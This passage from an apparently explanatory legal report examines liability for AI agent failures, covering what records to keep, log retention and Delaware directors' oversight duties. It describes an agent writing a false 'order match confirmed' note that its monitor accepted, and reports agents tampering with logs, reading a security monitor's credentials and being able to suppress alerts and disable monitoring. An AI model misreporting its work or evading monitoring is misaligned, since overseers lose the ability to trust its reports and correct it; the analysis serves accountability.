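| Model developer | Which version ran, and whom it told about the update | Version history, notices to customers and known faults |
| Chief operating officer | Why she accepted the risk | Dated decisions, the reports she saw and the requests she refused |

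In the surname case, these records would let the investigator compare the first wrong payment with a correct one from the day before the update. She could see that the model had received the right customer number and returned the wrong one, that the agent had added "order match confirmed", and that the monitor had received only this note. Without the original input, she would have only the agent's false note and a record that the monitor had accepted it.

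The log shows the order of events, but not who was at fault. The model's error came first, but the agent's developer could have caught it by testing the update, and the retailer by comparing tracking numbers. To determine fault, the investigator also needs human records, such as e-mails, test reports and minutes. These are needed in the Hugging Face case too, because the logs cannot show why a person decided on 27 June that the test could continue.

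Logs are also less reliable if the agents can access them. Greenblatt (2026), in a short post with the same title as the investigation, writes that some agents tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents also read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. California also alleges in its complaint, the Associated Press reports, that OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Before a court relies on a log, it should therefore ask who could have changed it.

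The retailer must also keep its records long enough. The EU's six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems may be too short, because the Product Liability Directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. But keeping every customer's messages for years would harm their privacy. A reasonable compromise is to delete most messages earlier, keep handoff records and payment data longer, and preserve everything about a case as soon as someone complains.

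### When directors may have to pay

Directors can be personally liable for ignoring a company's failures, although this is rare. The main American rule comes from a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, decided in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. In Stone v. Ritter (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach their duty if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly.

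In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the same court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a lower Delaware court held that senior officers have a similar duty within their own areas. At the retailer, those officers would include the chief operating officer.

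These suits usually recover money for the company, not for the people it harmed. They also concern the board's own system for learning about problems, not the software that monitors an agent. A retailer's directors would be safer from a lawsuit if they discussed a poor monitor's miss rate every month than if they never saw an excellent monitor's results, even if customers were no safer.

A wrong refund is probably too small for such a suit, unless the directors knew about a large, continuing loss and did nothing. Dangerous tests are more central to an AI developer's business, as food safety was to Blue Bell's. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the attack, a year after approving the company's restructuring. A subpoena demands evidence and does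 not mean that any director did wrong.

Under this duty, if the team that notices a warning like the one in late May never passes it on, the directors can truthfully say they did not know, and shareholders would have to prove that the board had made no real attempt to find out. California requires large developers to share employees' anonymous reports with their directors every quarter, which should make it harder for directors to claim they did not know.
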